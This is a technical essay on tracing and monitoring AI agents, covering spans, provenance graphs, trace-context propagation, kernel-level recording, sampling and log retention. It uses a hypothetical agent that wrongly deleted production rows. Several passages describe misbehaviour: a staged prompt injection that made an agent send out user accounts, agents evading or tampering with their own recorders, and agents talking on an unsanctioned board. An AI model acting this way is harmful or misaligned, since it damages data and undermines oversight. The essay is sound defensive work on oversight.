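To follow a note in both directions, software has to store the writer's trace and span identifiers with every memory record or file, and copy them into the span of whoever reads it. Ordinary files have no standard place for such identifiers, so they would need a separate index. The index would also have to cover versions, because the last agent to edit the notes may have had nothing to do with the wrong line. If a person typed the line into a text editor, there may be no span to point to. Steinder and Franke propose something similar, in which software could trace every output back through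 the reasoning, tool calls and memories behind it, including how fresh each memory was.

### Span links

OpenTelemetry can already record some of these connections with span links. A span link contains the trace and span identifiers of another span, which can be in a different trace, and can have attributes describing the connection. Links don't alter the tree, so a span can have one parent and many links. A merged disk write could link to every request whose data it contains. In the database run, span 13, which read the notes, could link to the month-old span in which the other agent wrote them.

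Links are less help within a single run. When the software makes model call 31, it has no information showing that the note will matter and the other 75 items won't. It could link the call to everything in its input, but doing this throughout the run would take 780 links between model calls alone. Linking each model call only to the one before it would take 39, and an investigator could derive the other 741 pairs by following the chain. But start times already give the order of the calls, so links between steps add almost nothing as long as the context window only grows.

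Links from the span for each model call to the steps whose text was in its input become useful once the software starts removing text. Suppose it deletes each tool result from the context window after an hour. The note is then no longer in the input of model call 31, but the input may still include a plan that the model wrote at call 6, which identifies the production database as the one to clean. An investigator could tell from the links that the note could only have affected the deletion indirectly, through text such as the plan, and would then know to look for where the model copied the wrong address into its plan. The links contain only identifiers, so they are useful even where a company has chosen not to record prompts.

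### Graphs of data

The provenance of a piece of data is its history, meaning what produced it and from what. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a standard called PROV for recording it. PROV has nodes for activities, as a trace does, but also for the data that the activities used and produced, and for the people or programs responsible. In a trace, a file is at most an attribute of some span. In a provenance graph it is a node, so two runs that never called each other can be connected through a file they both used:

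```
another agent's run, a month earlier
    edit_file
        │ wrote
        ▼
    setup notes
        │ input to
        ▼
trace 9c20
    read_file (span 13)
        │ returned
        ▼
    text of the notes
        │ input to
        ▼
    model call 31 (span 78)
        │ produced
        ▼
    request to delete rows
        │ input to
        ▼
    run_sql (span 79)
```

This graph contains the path that the tree lacks. (It leaves out the other model calls that had the notes in their input.)

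*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV to AI agents in scientific computing, where one agent's mistaken output can become another agent's input. It adds prompts, responses and decisions to the graph and connects them to the rest of the scientific workflow and its results. It collects some of this data through the Model Context Protocol, which lets it record exchanges between models and tools as they happen. In tests on a workflow environment that spanned edge devices (computers close to where the data originates), cloud servers and high-performance computers, it supported provenance queries and analyses of the agents' reliability.

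That is good evidence that such a graph is practical to collect, even across several facilities, but the graph doesn't show which part of a prompt mattered. If it treats the whole input of model call 31 as one piece of data, a single edge covers the note and the 75 other items. If it divides the input into 76 pieces, the edge from the note looks like the other 75. The diagram above shows only one of these edges, which is the main reason it looks conclusive.

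### Graphs of actions

Another approach builds the graph from a transcript after the run, so nobody has to change the agent. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) introduces one such graph, called Graphectory. Each node is a distinct action. Temporal edges record the order in which the agent acted, and structural edges record where it was working, for example by connecting a directory to a file and the file to a block of code. If the agent keeps returning to the same action, the repetition appears as a loop in the graph instead of hundreds more lines of transcript.

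*Graphectory Viewer* (2026) turns these graphs into an interactive tool, with a collection of 3,973 transcripts from two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The average transcript has 35,664 lines, and the average graph has about 35 nodes. Transcripts from SWE-agent running Claude 4 are the longest, averaging 144,587 lines, and their graphs average about 46 nodes. The evaluation found preliminary evidence that the viewer helps people more than raw logs do when they diagnose what an agent did. The viewer depends on rules that translate each agent's actions into the graph, and somebody has to write new rules for a new domain.

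For the database run, such a graph might quickly show an engineer that the agent had moved from one database to another, but it wouldn't connect the note to the deletion. The temporal edge into the deletion comes from the action just before it, and a structural edge would connect a database to its tables. Neither records that text from one action became input to another. Graphectory is better suited to finding odd patterns of behavior, such as repeated failed attempts, than to tracing where an idea came from.

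### Spans for reasoning

Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and that text may mention what the action was based on. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that records this reasoning without changes to the agent's code. The package wraps the agent's public functions so that each call produces one event when it starts and another when it finishes or fails. If a model's output contains a marked section of reasoning, the package logs that section as a separate "cognitive" event and returns the rest as the answer. OpenTelemetry's existing instrumentation adds spans for outside operations such as web requests and database queries. The reasoning spans sit inside the spans for the agent's function calls, and all the spans share a trace identifier.

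In the database run, the reasoning span for model call 31 might contain a sentence like "the setup notes give this address for the test database". An investigator could then go straight to the notes instead of checking 76 items, although the model's stated reasoning may not be a true account of its choice. But if the output has no marked reasoning, the package passes it on unchanged and logs no reasoning for that step.

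The package by AlSayyad and colleagues records that an agent's reasoning and its action belong to the same trace, along with their order and nesting. It does not record whether the reasoning caused the action, though they write that it links the two causally. The paper reports no experiment, so it gives no measurements of how often the package captures the reasoning behind a failure or of its overhead, which they claim is low.

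### Possible influence and actual cause

Tracing developers have long known that an edge in a trace doesn't necessarily mean one event caused another. Shkuro writes in *Mastering Distributed Tracing* that it is very difficult to know which activities are truly causally related, even with very invasive instrumentation. Most tracing systems therefore use Lamport's happens-before relation instead. An event happens before any later event in the same process, and the sending of a message happens before its receipt. The relation is also transitive, so if *a* happens before *b* and *b* happens before *c*, then *a* happens before *c*.

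Shkuro, who created Jaeger, warns that the happens-before relation can be "too indiscriminate" if people apply it liberally. A single agent with one growing context window is close to the worst case. Every model call happens before every later one, so in a run of 40 calls the relation holds for all 780 pairs and doesn't narrow down the possible causes.

With ordinary software, engineers can often narrow the list of possible causes because they know the program's rules. For example, in a simple database that stores one value under each name, the result of reading `x` depends on the most recent write to `x`. An engineer can ignore a thousand earlier writes to other names because somebody specified how the database works. Nobody can write a similar rule to identify which sentences in a language model's input a particular output depends on.

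The note in the database run is therefore a likely cause, but the model might instead have chosen the production database because its name looked like that of a test system, or because an earlier tool result listed it first. The spans, links and graphs could be identical in all three cases. Reasoning text might favor one explanation, but it would only be further evidence, since the model could have produced the same text for another reason.

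These records are more decisive when they rule out a cause. A file that the agent opened after model call 31 cannot have caused the deletion. A message that never entered the agent's context cannot have caused it either, unless it affected the agent another way, such as through a file or another agent. If the record of model call 31's input shows that it contained only 12 of the 76 earlier items, the other 64 can have had only an indirect effect. These conclusions require a complete record, because a missing link may only mean that no software recorded the connection.

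To find out whether the note caused the deletion, someone has to change it, rerun the agent from that point several times, and see how often the model still orders the deletion.

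## Following work into tools, other agents and outside systems

In the database run, the agent's software passed the delete command to a tool server, which passed it to the database. If the tool server and the database both record spans under the agent's trace identifier, an investigator can follow the deletion from the model's request to the table that lost its rows. If they don't, the trace ends at span 79, which contains little more than the tool's name, a duration of one second and a successful result.

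### The traceparent header

Dapper could pass its identifiers between servers because nearly all of Google's programs used the same library for remote calls. Programs from different companies need a common format instead. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines one for web requests, a header called `traceparent`. With made-up identifiers, the header for the deletion might be:

```
traceparent: 00-9c20a41be77d4f0c8a5361d2be90f417-5d0e7b12c9a4f638-01
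```

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | `00` | The version of the format |
| `trace-id` | `9c20…f417` | The trace identifier of the database run |
| `parent-id` | `5d0e…f638` | The identifier of the span that made this call, here span 79 |
| `trace-flags` | `01` | Eight on/off settings, of which the standard uses only the last: whether the caller may have recorded this trace |

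When the tool server receives this header, it opens a span with `5d0e…f638` as the parent. When it calls the database, it sends a header with the same trace identifier but with the identifier of its own span in the third field. The database's span is therefore two levels below span 79, and it can include the database's name, which span 79 lacks by default.

A program can forward the header unchanged without recording any spans. The next program's span then appears directly under the span of the last program that recorded one, and the tree doesn't show the program in between.

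W3C Trace Context lets a receiver ignore the sampled flag because the caller may be abusing it, have a bug, or be under a lighter load than the receiver. So a flag of `01` from the agent doesn't guarantee that the database kept its span.

If the header is missing or malformed, the receiver creates a new trace identifier. The request still succeeds without an error message, but the work is now split between two traces. Some services restart traces deliberately, because the header lets a recipient work out which requests belong together. W3C asks them to do this as rarely as possible. After a restart, the caller has no standard way to learn the new identifier. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) plans a way to return context with a response, which would help with this. The next version of the standard was still a candidate in August 2025, and a W3C notice describes its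 main change as another flag, which concerns whether the trace identifier is random.

### Tool calls

The 2021 standard covers only web requests and leaves other protocols to define their own formats. The Model Context Protocol needs one because a tool server on the same computer as the agent may exchange messages with it through standard input and output, where there are no web headers. The identifiers therefore go inside the message, in a field called `_meta`:

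```
"method": "tools/call",
"params": {
  "name": "run_sql",
  "arguments": { "query": "DELETE FROM …" },
  "_meta": {
    "traceparent": "00-9c20a41be77d4f0c8a5361d2be90f417-5d0e7b12c9a4f638-01"
  }
}
```

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), is dated July 28, 2026 and reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` (for data specific to one tracing product) and `baggage` (for other values that should travel with the work). Protocol names normally start with a prefix, but some libraries already used these three without one. According to the accepted Model Context Protocol proposal, traces would break if other developers added a prefix. Cole has proposed the same convention for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects client programs to agents. Baggage could be especially useful to an investigator. Kube Agentic Networking, a Kubernetes group, proposes using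 it for the identifier of the user who delegated authority to the agent, so a tool's own records could include that identifier too.

The specification sets the format but doesn't require anyone to send the context, and support in libraries is uneven. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the official Ruby library delivers the three values unchanged, but the server's developer has to connect them to a tracing system. Strands Agents, an agent framework, adds the context to outgoing tool calls, but with version 1 of the official `mcp` package, its server-side support covers only tool servers in the same process. Version 2 passes on the context automatically.

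A tool server without this context has little else to show which run a request came from. Under the July revision, one connection can carry requests from several unrelated tasks, so the server's owner can't assume that everything on a connection came from one run. Requests usually include the client's name and version, but the client supplies these and the protocol doesn't verify them.

### Messages between agents

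The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent find another and send it tasks. It uses ordinary web requests, so each task can carry the `traceparent` header. *Tracing Remote Agents*, part of the documentation for the AG2 agent framework, describes how this header gives both agents' spans the same trace identifier. The vendor Openlayer describes the same behavior for the protocol's Python and JavaScript libraries.

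A shared identifier puts two agents' spans in one trace, but an investigator may also want to know which message passed between them. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that adds a span on each side of a message. In the paper's small example, a Planner agent writes a plan and sends it to a Coder agent. An `a2a_send` span records the sending and an `a2a_receive` span records the receipt. Both include the two agents' identifiers, a message identifier, a short preview of the text and a hash that changes if any character changes. The message carries the trace context. If there is a send span but no receive span, the message may have been lost or the receiver may lack instrumentation. Two different hashes would suggest that the text changed on the way.

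Seyedghorban and colleagues tested the tool by delaying one message by a second, on 30 programming tasks with five runs each. The two-agent example took 1.3 seconds longer on average. In ChatDev, a larger system whose agents design, write and test software, the mean slowdown was 59 seconds and the median was 6.6 seconds. They attribute the ChatDev slowdown to the delay spreading through later steps. But a delay doesn't change the text the models receive, and ChatDev's runs vary anyway, so part of the difference may be due to chance. The experiment measured slowdowns but didn't test whether the tool helps someone find an unknown fault.

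*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system whose agents don't pass on the trace context. Six agents, which communicate through Agent2Agent, turn an engineer's request into charts and recommendations. Five of them record their model and tool calls with software based on OpenTelemetry, but each writes its own log, so anyone following a request has to join the logs afterwards. Siddharth and colleagues write that passing the trace context between agents "would make this direct".

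Joining the logs may still leave a gap, because the agent that generates schemas (descriptions of the data a source offers) isn't among the five. In the paper's example of a question about costs, that agent does the first step after the orchestrator divides up the work. Without a shared identifier, investigators also have to match the logs using clues such as times and the text of each task. This is manageable for a single request but much harder when several engineers ask similar questions at once.

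### Work that shared libraries miss

Dapper's designers assumed that nearly all work passed through a few shared libraries, which was almost true at Google. Engineers could fix the few exceptions, such as programs that used raw network sockets, one at a time if they mattered enough. An agent can create another gap in the trace at any step by writing a new program.

Suppose the database agent writes a script, `clean.py`, and runs it from the command line instead of calling `run_sql`. The trace contains a span for the command, with its duration and whether it succeeded. If the company records content, the trace may also contain the script's text. The trace doesn't show which rows the script deleted, because the script has no instrumentation. The package by AlSayyad and colleagues can record database and web calls by modifying common libraries while the agent runs, but those changes affect only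 the agent's process, and the script runs in a new one. The best record of the deletions is probably the database's log, if it includes individual commands.

The script can also outlive the tool call. If the agent starts it in the background, the call returns within a second, and the run may be over while the script is still deleting rows. The trace shows a short, successful span that ended long before the deletions did. The operating system's process records, if someone turned them on, can show when the script stopped and which process started it. If the agent schedules the script for 3 a.m. instead, the system's scheduler starts it, and the chain of parent processes no longer leads back to the agent. An investigator would need the schedule and a record of who last changed it.

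If one run saves a note and another reads it a week later, the first run's trace can contain a span for the write and the second run's trace a span for the read, at least when the agents use a file tool rather than a shell command. If no span link connects the two, version history or a file-access log may show who changed the note and when. Agents can also communicate through anything they can all write to. According to the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 on an unsanctioned message board.

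When an agent uses an outside service, its own trace can include the address, time and status of each request. What the service did next is recorded in somebody else's log, which the investigator has to ask for. The two records are easy to match if they contain the same identifier. Sigelman and colleagues report that Google engineers used trace identifiers to join Dapper's traces to search queries in a separate, secure log store, and so listed the queries that were slow in each part of the search system. If an outside service didn't keep the identifier, the investigator has to match the records by account, network address and time. Two agents that share an account may then be impossible to tell apart, which is a good reason to give each agent its own account.

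### Recording from the operating system

A program must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's core (the kernel), to open a file, start another program or connect to another machine. This is true even if the program has no instrumentation, so *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses system calls to record an agent without changing its code. It relies on eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel.

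AgentSight collects the text that passes between the agent and the model. Agents encrypt this traffic, so AgentSight attaches probes to the functions that send and receive data in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, and copies the text before encryption or after decryption. It also collects kernel events, such as programs starting, files opening and network connections. A busy machine produces a huge number of these events, so a filter in the kernel keeps only those from the agent's process and its descendants.

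The tool then has to match the model's responses to the events that followed. It uses three clues:

- **Process lineage:** the event came from the agent or from a process that the agent started, directly or through others.
- **Time:** the event came shortly after the response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a filename, web address or command from the response appears again in the system call.

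If the model's response contains `python clean.py`, and 200 milliseconds later a descendant of the agent starts Python with `clean.py` as its argument, all three clues link the process to that response. Zheng and colleagues write that the clues "definitively establish causal relationships", but they also describe the matching as heuristic, which seems more accurate. Two commands that the model requests together fall into the same window, so timing cannot distinguish them. If `clean.py` waits a minute before it opens a file, the file opening falls outside the window, and lineage connects it to the agent but not to a particular response.

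Once the events are matched, a second language model checks the log for anything suspicious. In one test, an agent was told to download and build a C project. The project's README led it to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent followed the prompt and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and merged 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the sequence a high attack score. This was a single staged attack, so it doesn't show how often the tool would raise false alarms. In another test, six coding agents produced 3,153 merged events, which showed that some agents were delaying each other by locking the same files. A record of the messages between agents might have missed this, because the interference happened through the file system.

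Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead by timing Claude Code on three tasks, each run three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling the repository, an average of 2.9%. The code-writing task took about 23 seconds, so 4.9% is roughly one second, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much. The overhead is probably small, but three runs are too few to give an exact figure.

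Sigelman and colleagues wanted Dapper's traces to include kernel events as well. Google had tools for recording these events, but Dapper kept its trace context in each program's memory, and connecting the events to that context in a general and unobtrusive way was difficult. In 2010 they were investigating a compromise in which programs would take snapshots of a few kernel measurements and attach them to the current span.

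AgentSight instead infers the connection, much as some early tracing systems inferred which messages belonged together. Inference is easier for an agent than for a web server, which may handle thousands of requests at once. An agent may take only a few steps a minute, and its commands often appear word for word in the model's output. But the matching doesn't use trace identifiers, so adding these events to an OpenTelemetry trace would require another matching step, perhaps by process ID and time.

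AgentSight's design also implies some gaps in what it records. The filter keeps only the agent's descendants, so it would discard events from the script that the scheduler starts at 3 a.m. AgentSight records one machine, so if the agent logs in to another, the record contains the connection but not what happened there. When the agent's loop runs on a provider's servers, there is little to record locally. A program with its own encryption code may lack the functions that the probes attach to, and the model's text would then be missing. Kernel events can show that `clean.py` connected to a database server, but not which rows it deleted.

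AlSayyad and colleagues criticize system-level recording because it gives only a limited connection between what an agent infers and what the machine executes. Zheng and colleagues criticize recording inside the agent's software because a single shell command can bypass it. Both criticisms are fair, and it makes sense to use both methods because they miss different things.

### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

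The kernel boundary is tamper-proof, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, only while the agent lacks administrator rights on the machine. With those rights, the agent could stop AgentSight or delete whatever the tool had stored there.

Instrumentation inside the agent's own software is easier to disturb. Unless somebody has restricted them, the agent's commands run with the same permissions as that software, so a command can edit a log on the same disk, switch off tracing or stop the program that sends the spans. An agent asked to free space on a full disk may delete the trace files because they are large, without any motive to hide something. It could also create false records, since a `traceparent` header has no signature. W3C warns that an attacker could forge trace identifiers and make monitoring data unusable.

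Dapper had a milder version of this problem because its spans stayed on the traced machine's disk until collection. Service owners could also turn tracing off, so the Dapper team occasionally checked whether any had. Those who had were usually worried about overhead. Each time, measurements showed the overhead was negligible, and tracing went back on.

A company can't count on settling the matter with an agent in that way, so it is safer to run the recorder under a separate account, preferably on another machine, and to store the records where the agent can't change or delete them. If the agent's software has to send its own spans, its credentials should only allow it to add records. The tool server and the database can also keep their own logs, which don't depend on the agent's software working properly.

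Separate storage protects records only after they arrive, and the agent's software can send false spans or leave some out. An investigator therefore has to compare the trace with a log that the agent could not write to. If the database's log contains a deletion at 2:20:10 and the trace has no span for it, the trace is incomplete, whether the cause was a crash, a missing library or something the agent did.

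## Choosing what content to record and how long to keep it

Spans in Google's Dapper averaged 426 bytes and contained no content, and Dapper's first production version kept only about one trace in 1,024. Even so, by 2010 Google was generating more than a terabyte of sampled trace data a day, and engineers wanted it kept for at least two weeks. A company that runs agents has far fewer traces to store, but each can contain much more text, which investigators often need.

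### Why one trace in a thousand was enough

Sigelman and colleagues measured how tracing with Dapper affected the performance of a web search cluster. The average search took 16.3% longer when Dapper traced every request and 4.12% longer when it traced one in eight. When it traced one in 1,024, any difference was within the measurement error.

This overhead matters much less for an agent. Dapper took 204 nanoseconds to create and close a root span and 176 nanoseconds for any other span. At that speed, the 101 spans in the database run would take about 18 microseconds in total, spread over three hours. Writing them to disk takes longer, but it would hardly slow an agent that waits several seconds for each model response.

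Sampling can also lose the one trace that an engineer wants. Sigelman and colleagues argue that this rarely matters in a busy service, because a notable pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times. If the sampler keeps each trace with a probability of 1/1024, the chance that it keeps at least one of *n* occurrences is

1 − (1 − 1/1024)^*n*

| Times the event happens | Chance of at least one trace |
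|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The argument holds up well for web search. At 10,000 requests a second, a fault that affects one request in a million happens 864 times a day, so a week's sample will almost certainly include it. But suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day and one run in 1,000 fails in a particular way. With only ten such failures a day, it would take 71 days to have an even chance of keeping one trace. The production database lost its rows only once, so the chance of having that trace is 0.1%.

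The chance of keeping all the evidence is lower when it is in two traces. Dapper's collection system turned each trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and kept the trace if the number was below a threshold, so it kept or discarded all of a trace's spans together. But the cleanup run and the run that wrote the setup notes a month earlier have different identifiers, so they would be sampled separately. At a sampling rate of 1/1024, the chance of keeping both is about one in a million.

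Sigelman and colleagues were introducing adaptive sampling, which aims for a set number of traces per unit of time, so that a service with little traffic automatically keeps a larger share. They also wrote that a service with dozens of requests a second could trace all of them without excessive overhead. Ten thousand agent runs a day is about one every nine seconds, so by Dapper's standard the company should trace every run.

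### Choosing which traces to keep

Head sampling, the method with the least overhead, decides whether to record a trace when the trace starts. The sampled flag in the `traceparent` header passes this decision to the other programs in the trace, which record nothing if the trace was not selected. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that Jaeger keeps 0.1% of traces by default and that some production systems keep as few as 0.001%.

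A head sampler decides whether to keep a run before the model has taken any action, so it cannot follow a rule such as "keep every run that deletes something". It has little information later in the run either. For a tool call, the only attribute that OpenTelemetry specifies should be set before the sampling decision is the operation's name, `execute_tool`.

With tail sampling, programs record every trace and send it to collectors, which can check for errors or long delays before discarding most traces. This saves storage, but the company still pays to produce and transmit every trace. Zhang and colleagues estimate that tail sampling needs 100 times the collecting capacity of head sampling at 1%. Collectors also typically wait only about ten seconds for a trace's spans to arrive, which is too short for a run that lasts three hours.

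Zhang and colleagues propose a third method, retroactive sampling, which they implemented in a system called Hindsight. Each machine records every request it handles, but only in its own memory, where new data gradually overwrites old data. If a program detects a symptom such as an error or an unusually long delay, it sends out the trace identifier. Each machine stores the addresses of the machines before and after it on the request's path, so a coordinator can follow these addresses and collect the rest of the trace before it is overwritten. The coordinator can also collect related traces, such as those of the requests ahead of a slow one in a queue.

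In tests, Hindsight recorded every request and changed response times and throughput by less than 3.5%, even when each machine produced more than 200 MB of trace data a second. One test used 93 services modeled on traffic at Alibaba. The test program labeled a random 1% of requests as problems and reported them to Hindsight, so this test measured how well Hindsight collects traces but not how well it detects problems.

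Detection is the harder part with agents. Zhang and colleagues limit Hindsight to symptoms that a program can detect soon after the cause, because a machine may overwrite its trace data within tens of seconds. Steinder and Franke point out that a web request's success code is not evidence that an agent did the right thing. In the database run, the deletion reported success, and the model had read the outdated note two hours earlier. A tail sampler that looks for errors would have discarded this trace, and Hindsight would have overwritten it long before a customer complained.

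Because there are so few runs, the company can keep all of them for some weeks before choosing which to keep longer. At Dapper's average span size, 10,000 runs like the database run would produce about 430 MB of spans a day. After those weeks, software could keep the runs connected to an incident, the runs that included risky actions such as deletions or payments, and a small random sample for comparison. Each trace should include the probability that it was kept, as in Dapper's adaptive scheme. Otherwise an engineer who counts the deletions in the collection will conclude that agents delete things far more often than they do.

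### How much text a run contains

The 430 MB a day does not include content. To estimate how much content would add, suppose the input to the first model call in the database run is 5,000 tokens long, and each later input is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before. If the software logs the full input of all 40 calls, it stores

40 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 200,000 + 1,560,000 = 1,760,000 tokens.

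English text takes very roughly four bytes per token.

| What the company stores | Tokens | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 101 spans of Dapper's average size | none | 43 KB |
| The input of model call 40 | 83,000 | 332 KB |
| The inputs of all 40 model calls | 1,760,000 | 7 MB |

An agent's spans usually have more attributes than Dapper's did, so the first figure is probably too low. The full inputs are still over 100 times larger, mostly because they repeat text. The software logs the setup notes 35 times, once for each model call from 6 to 40. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so a run of 80 calls would need 27 MB, nearly four times as much as a run of 40.

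The software can avoid most of this repetition by storing the starting text once and then just what each step adds, as long as the context window only grows. To rebuild the input of model call 31, an investigator joins the starting text to the first 30 additions. The whole run takes 332 KB to store this way, plus the final output, which never becomes part of an input. The software should also store the tool definitions and any changes to them, because the model receives those too.

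### When additions are not enough

Rebuilding the input this way gives the wrong answer if the software has removed or rewritten earlier text. Suppose that just before model call 25 it replaces everything after the starting text with a summary of 3,000 tokens. The real input of model call 31 is then

5,000 + 3,000 + 6 × 2,000 = 20,000 tokens.

An investigator who joins the additions gets 65,000 tokens, including the outdated note, when the model had only the summary. The rebuilt text looks normal, but someone could detect the problem by comparing its token count with the span's input token count. That comparison wouldn't detect an edit that replaced one line with another of the same length.

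A safer method is to store each message once and record, for each model call, an ordered list of references to the messages in its input. A summary or an edited message counts as a new message. In the database run, the lists would contain about 2,000 references, or 64 KB at 32 bytes each. That brings the total to about 0.4 MB, and the investigator can rebuild every input whether or not the software changed earlier text. For an agent that edits its context, this seems well worth the extra storage.

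### The argument over recording content

Dapper could leave content out because timing was usually enough to find the slow part of a system. Without content, the trace of the database run omits the address in the notes and the command that deleted the rows. An investigator may also be unable to recover the original notes from the file, because whoever discovers the damage is likely to correct them.

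Huo and colleagues write that many agent failures are visible only in the full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results. They add that this sequence can exceed 100,000 tokens for a long task, most of them irrelevant to any one failure. But nobody can tell beforehand which part will matter, so a company that records only selected steps may well leave out the one it needs.

The argument against recording content is that an agent's input can include almost anything the agent has access to. If it queries a customer table, the results may contain names and addresses of people who have never heard of the agent. A configuration file may contain passwords. Many engineers need access to traces, but most have no reason to read customers' records. Logging full inputs makes this worse, since it can create dozens of copies of a customer's details, all of which need deleting if the customer asks.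 Storing each message once helps with this too.

Sigelman and colleagues acknowledged that content might help explain slow requests but treated privacy as non-negotiable. Such a rule can make faults considerably harder to investigate. In 2025, privacy limits hampered Anthropic's engineers as they investigated faults in the company's own service. For an agent that can delete data or spend money, the reasons to record content seem to outweigh the reasons not to, provided that few people can read it.

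### Ways to limit the exposure

OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentation record no content by default, because the text is often sensitive and large. Developers can turn on individual attributes, which would contain the following in the database run:

| Opt-in attribute | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | The agent's standing instructions, if the software sends them separately |
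| `gen_ai.input.messages` | The text in the model's input, with the notes if they were still there |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | The model's request to delete rows |
| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | The tools available to the model |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | The database command |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | The text of the notes, or the database's reply |

Recording only tool arguments would show an investigator the command but not the text that led to it. Omitting tool results while recording model inputs protects very little, since most results become part of the next input.

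OpenTelemetry says recording content on spans works best where the volume is manageable and the storage meets any privacy rules, such as in testing before release. In production, where volume or privacy is a concern, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference on the span. Engineers can then view timings without having access to the content, and the company can delete the spans and the content on different dates.

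A developer can store the text elsewhere by supplying a function that uploads it during each model call. Instrumentation that supports this should run the function even for traces that the sampler skips, so that a company can sample its spans and still keep all of the text. The upload should then include the trace and span identifiers, because the span that would have held a reference to the text may not exist. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry had not settled on a common way to write these references.

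The same function can change the text, and if the instrumentation also records content on spans, the spans will contain the changed version. Some instrumentation can also shorten long messages. The recorded input may therefore differ from what the model received, so an investigator should find out which of these settings were on before concluding that a sentence was missing from the model's input.

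Hashes reveal much less than the text does. The tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues can record hashes of model inputs, tool arguments and messages. If an investigator already has a copy of the suspect notes, a matching hash confirms that the agent read that version. But nobody can read the notes from the hash, so it doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. A hash of the whole input is harder to use than one for each message, because a difference anywhere in the input changes it. A plain hash doesn't protect short, predictable text. For example, there are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The short previews that the tool can record next to its hashes are ordinary text and may contain personal details.

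Redaction replaces sensitive parts of the text, such as names and passwords, before the software stores it. It works best when the sensitive parts have nothing to do with the incident. In the database run, a filter might treat the production database's address as a secret and replace it with `REDACTED` in both the notes and the command. The investigator could then not tell that the two addresses were the same. If the filter instead gives each value its own label, so that one address always becomes `DB_1` and another `DB_2`, the investigator can see that the addresses match without seeing the address itself. Filters also miss some sensitive text, so redacted text still needs restricted access.

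### How long to keep the records

Keeping traces for two weeks suited Dapper's users, who were mostly trying to find out why a service was slow. That would be too short for the database run, because the other agent wrote the setup notes a month before the deletion, and its trace would have expired about two weeks before anyone needed it. It makes sense to keep the trace of an agent's run for at least as long as the notes or memory records it wrote remain in use.

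Storage costs don't rule out keeping full inputs for six months. With 10,000 runs a day like the database run, they would take about 13 TB, slightly less than two weeks of Dapper's data in 2010. Storing only the additions would take about 0.6 TB.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will require logs from some systems to be kept for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26*, in its text as of May 2026, applies this minimum to organizations that use high-risk systems and covers automatically generated logs under their control. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the rule for providers of such systems, gives the same minimum. Under both rules, the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially data protection law, can override it. Neither rule specifies whether the logs must include prompts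 and outputs.

These rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

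An agent that cleans up a company's test databases is probably not high-risk, so the six-month minimum wouldn't apply to it. The EU's data protection law would still apply to any personal data in the agent's records, and it bars companies from keeping such data longer than its purpose requires. A company therefore needs a reason for the period it chooses, and the time it usually takes to discover damage is a good one. It can keep spans without content for longer, since they are small and contain much less personal data.

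Someone also has to be able to stop automatic deletion when an incident is discovered, for the run that did the damage and for any earlier runs whose notes it read. The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep the data and documents it needs to assess their compliance.

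## Finding the faulty step and testing it by rerunning

A complete trace of the database run gives an engineer 101 spans to choose from. Following the slowest path and looking for the first error don't work well for narrowing down an agent's spans, although both methods are dependable for an ordinary web service.

### Slow spans and first errors

If a request was slow, the engineer follows the critical path, which leads from A to C and then to E in the five-server example. If a request failed, the engineer looks for the earliest error. If E had returned an error, C could not have finished its work and would have returned an error to A, which would have returned one to the user. Of the spans with an error status, E's would be the deepest and the first to end, so the engineer would start there.

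Sigelman and colleagues report that a few example traces were usually enough to find the root cause of a catastrophic failure, although Dapper could locate a slowdown but not always show its cause. Dapper also exposed some calls that succeeded but were wrong. The team that checked advertisements had traces of queries that had gone needlessly to the master database, which used more resources than its read-only copies. These queries produced no errors, but the team could recognize them because it knew which database they should use.

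The engineer had asked for a cleanup of a test database, so a similar rule could catch the agent's deletion if the trace includes the database's name. But the rule wouldn't identify which of the earlier model calls had gone wrong, because they were all recorded as successful, as was the deletion.

Errors can also mislead, because agents often recover from them. Suppose tool call 3 had failed because of a mistyped filename and the model had corrected the name in its next call. The first error in the trace would have nothing to do with the deletion. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of autonomous agents, includes a manual reading of 100 failed runs. The agent hit a tool error and never got past it in only 8.2% of the failures. The most common problem, at 21.9%, was that the agent acted on an assumption without reading the data it had been given.

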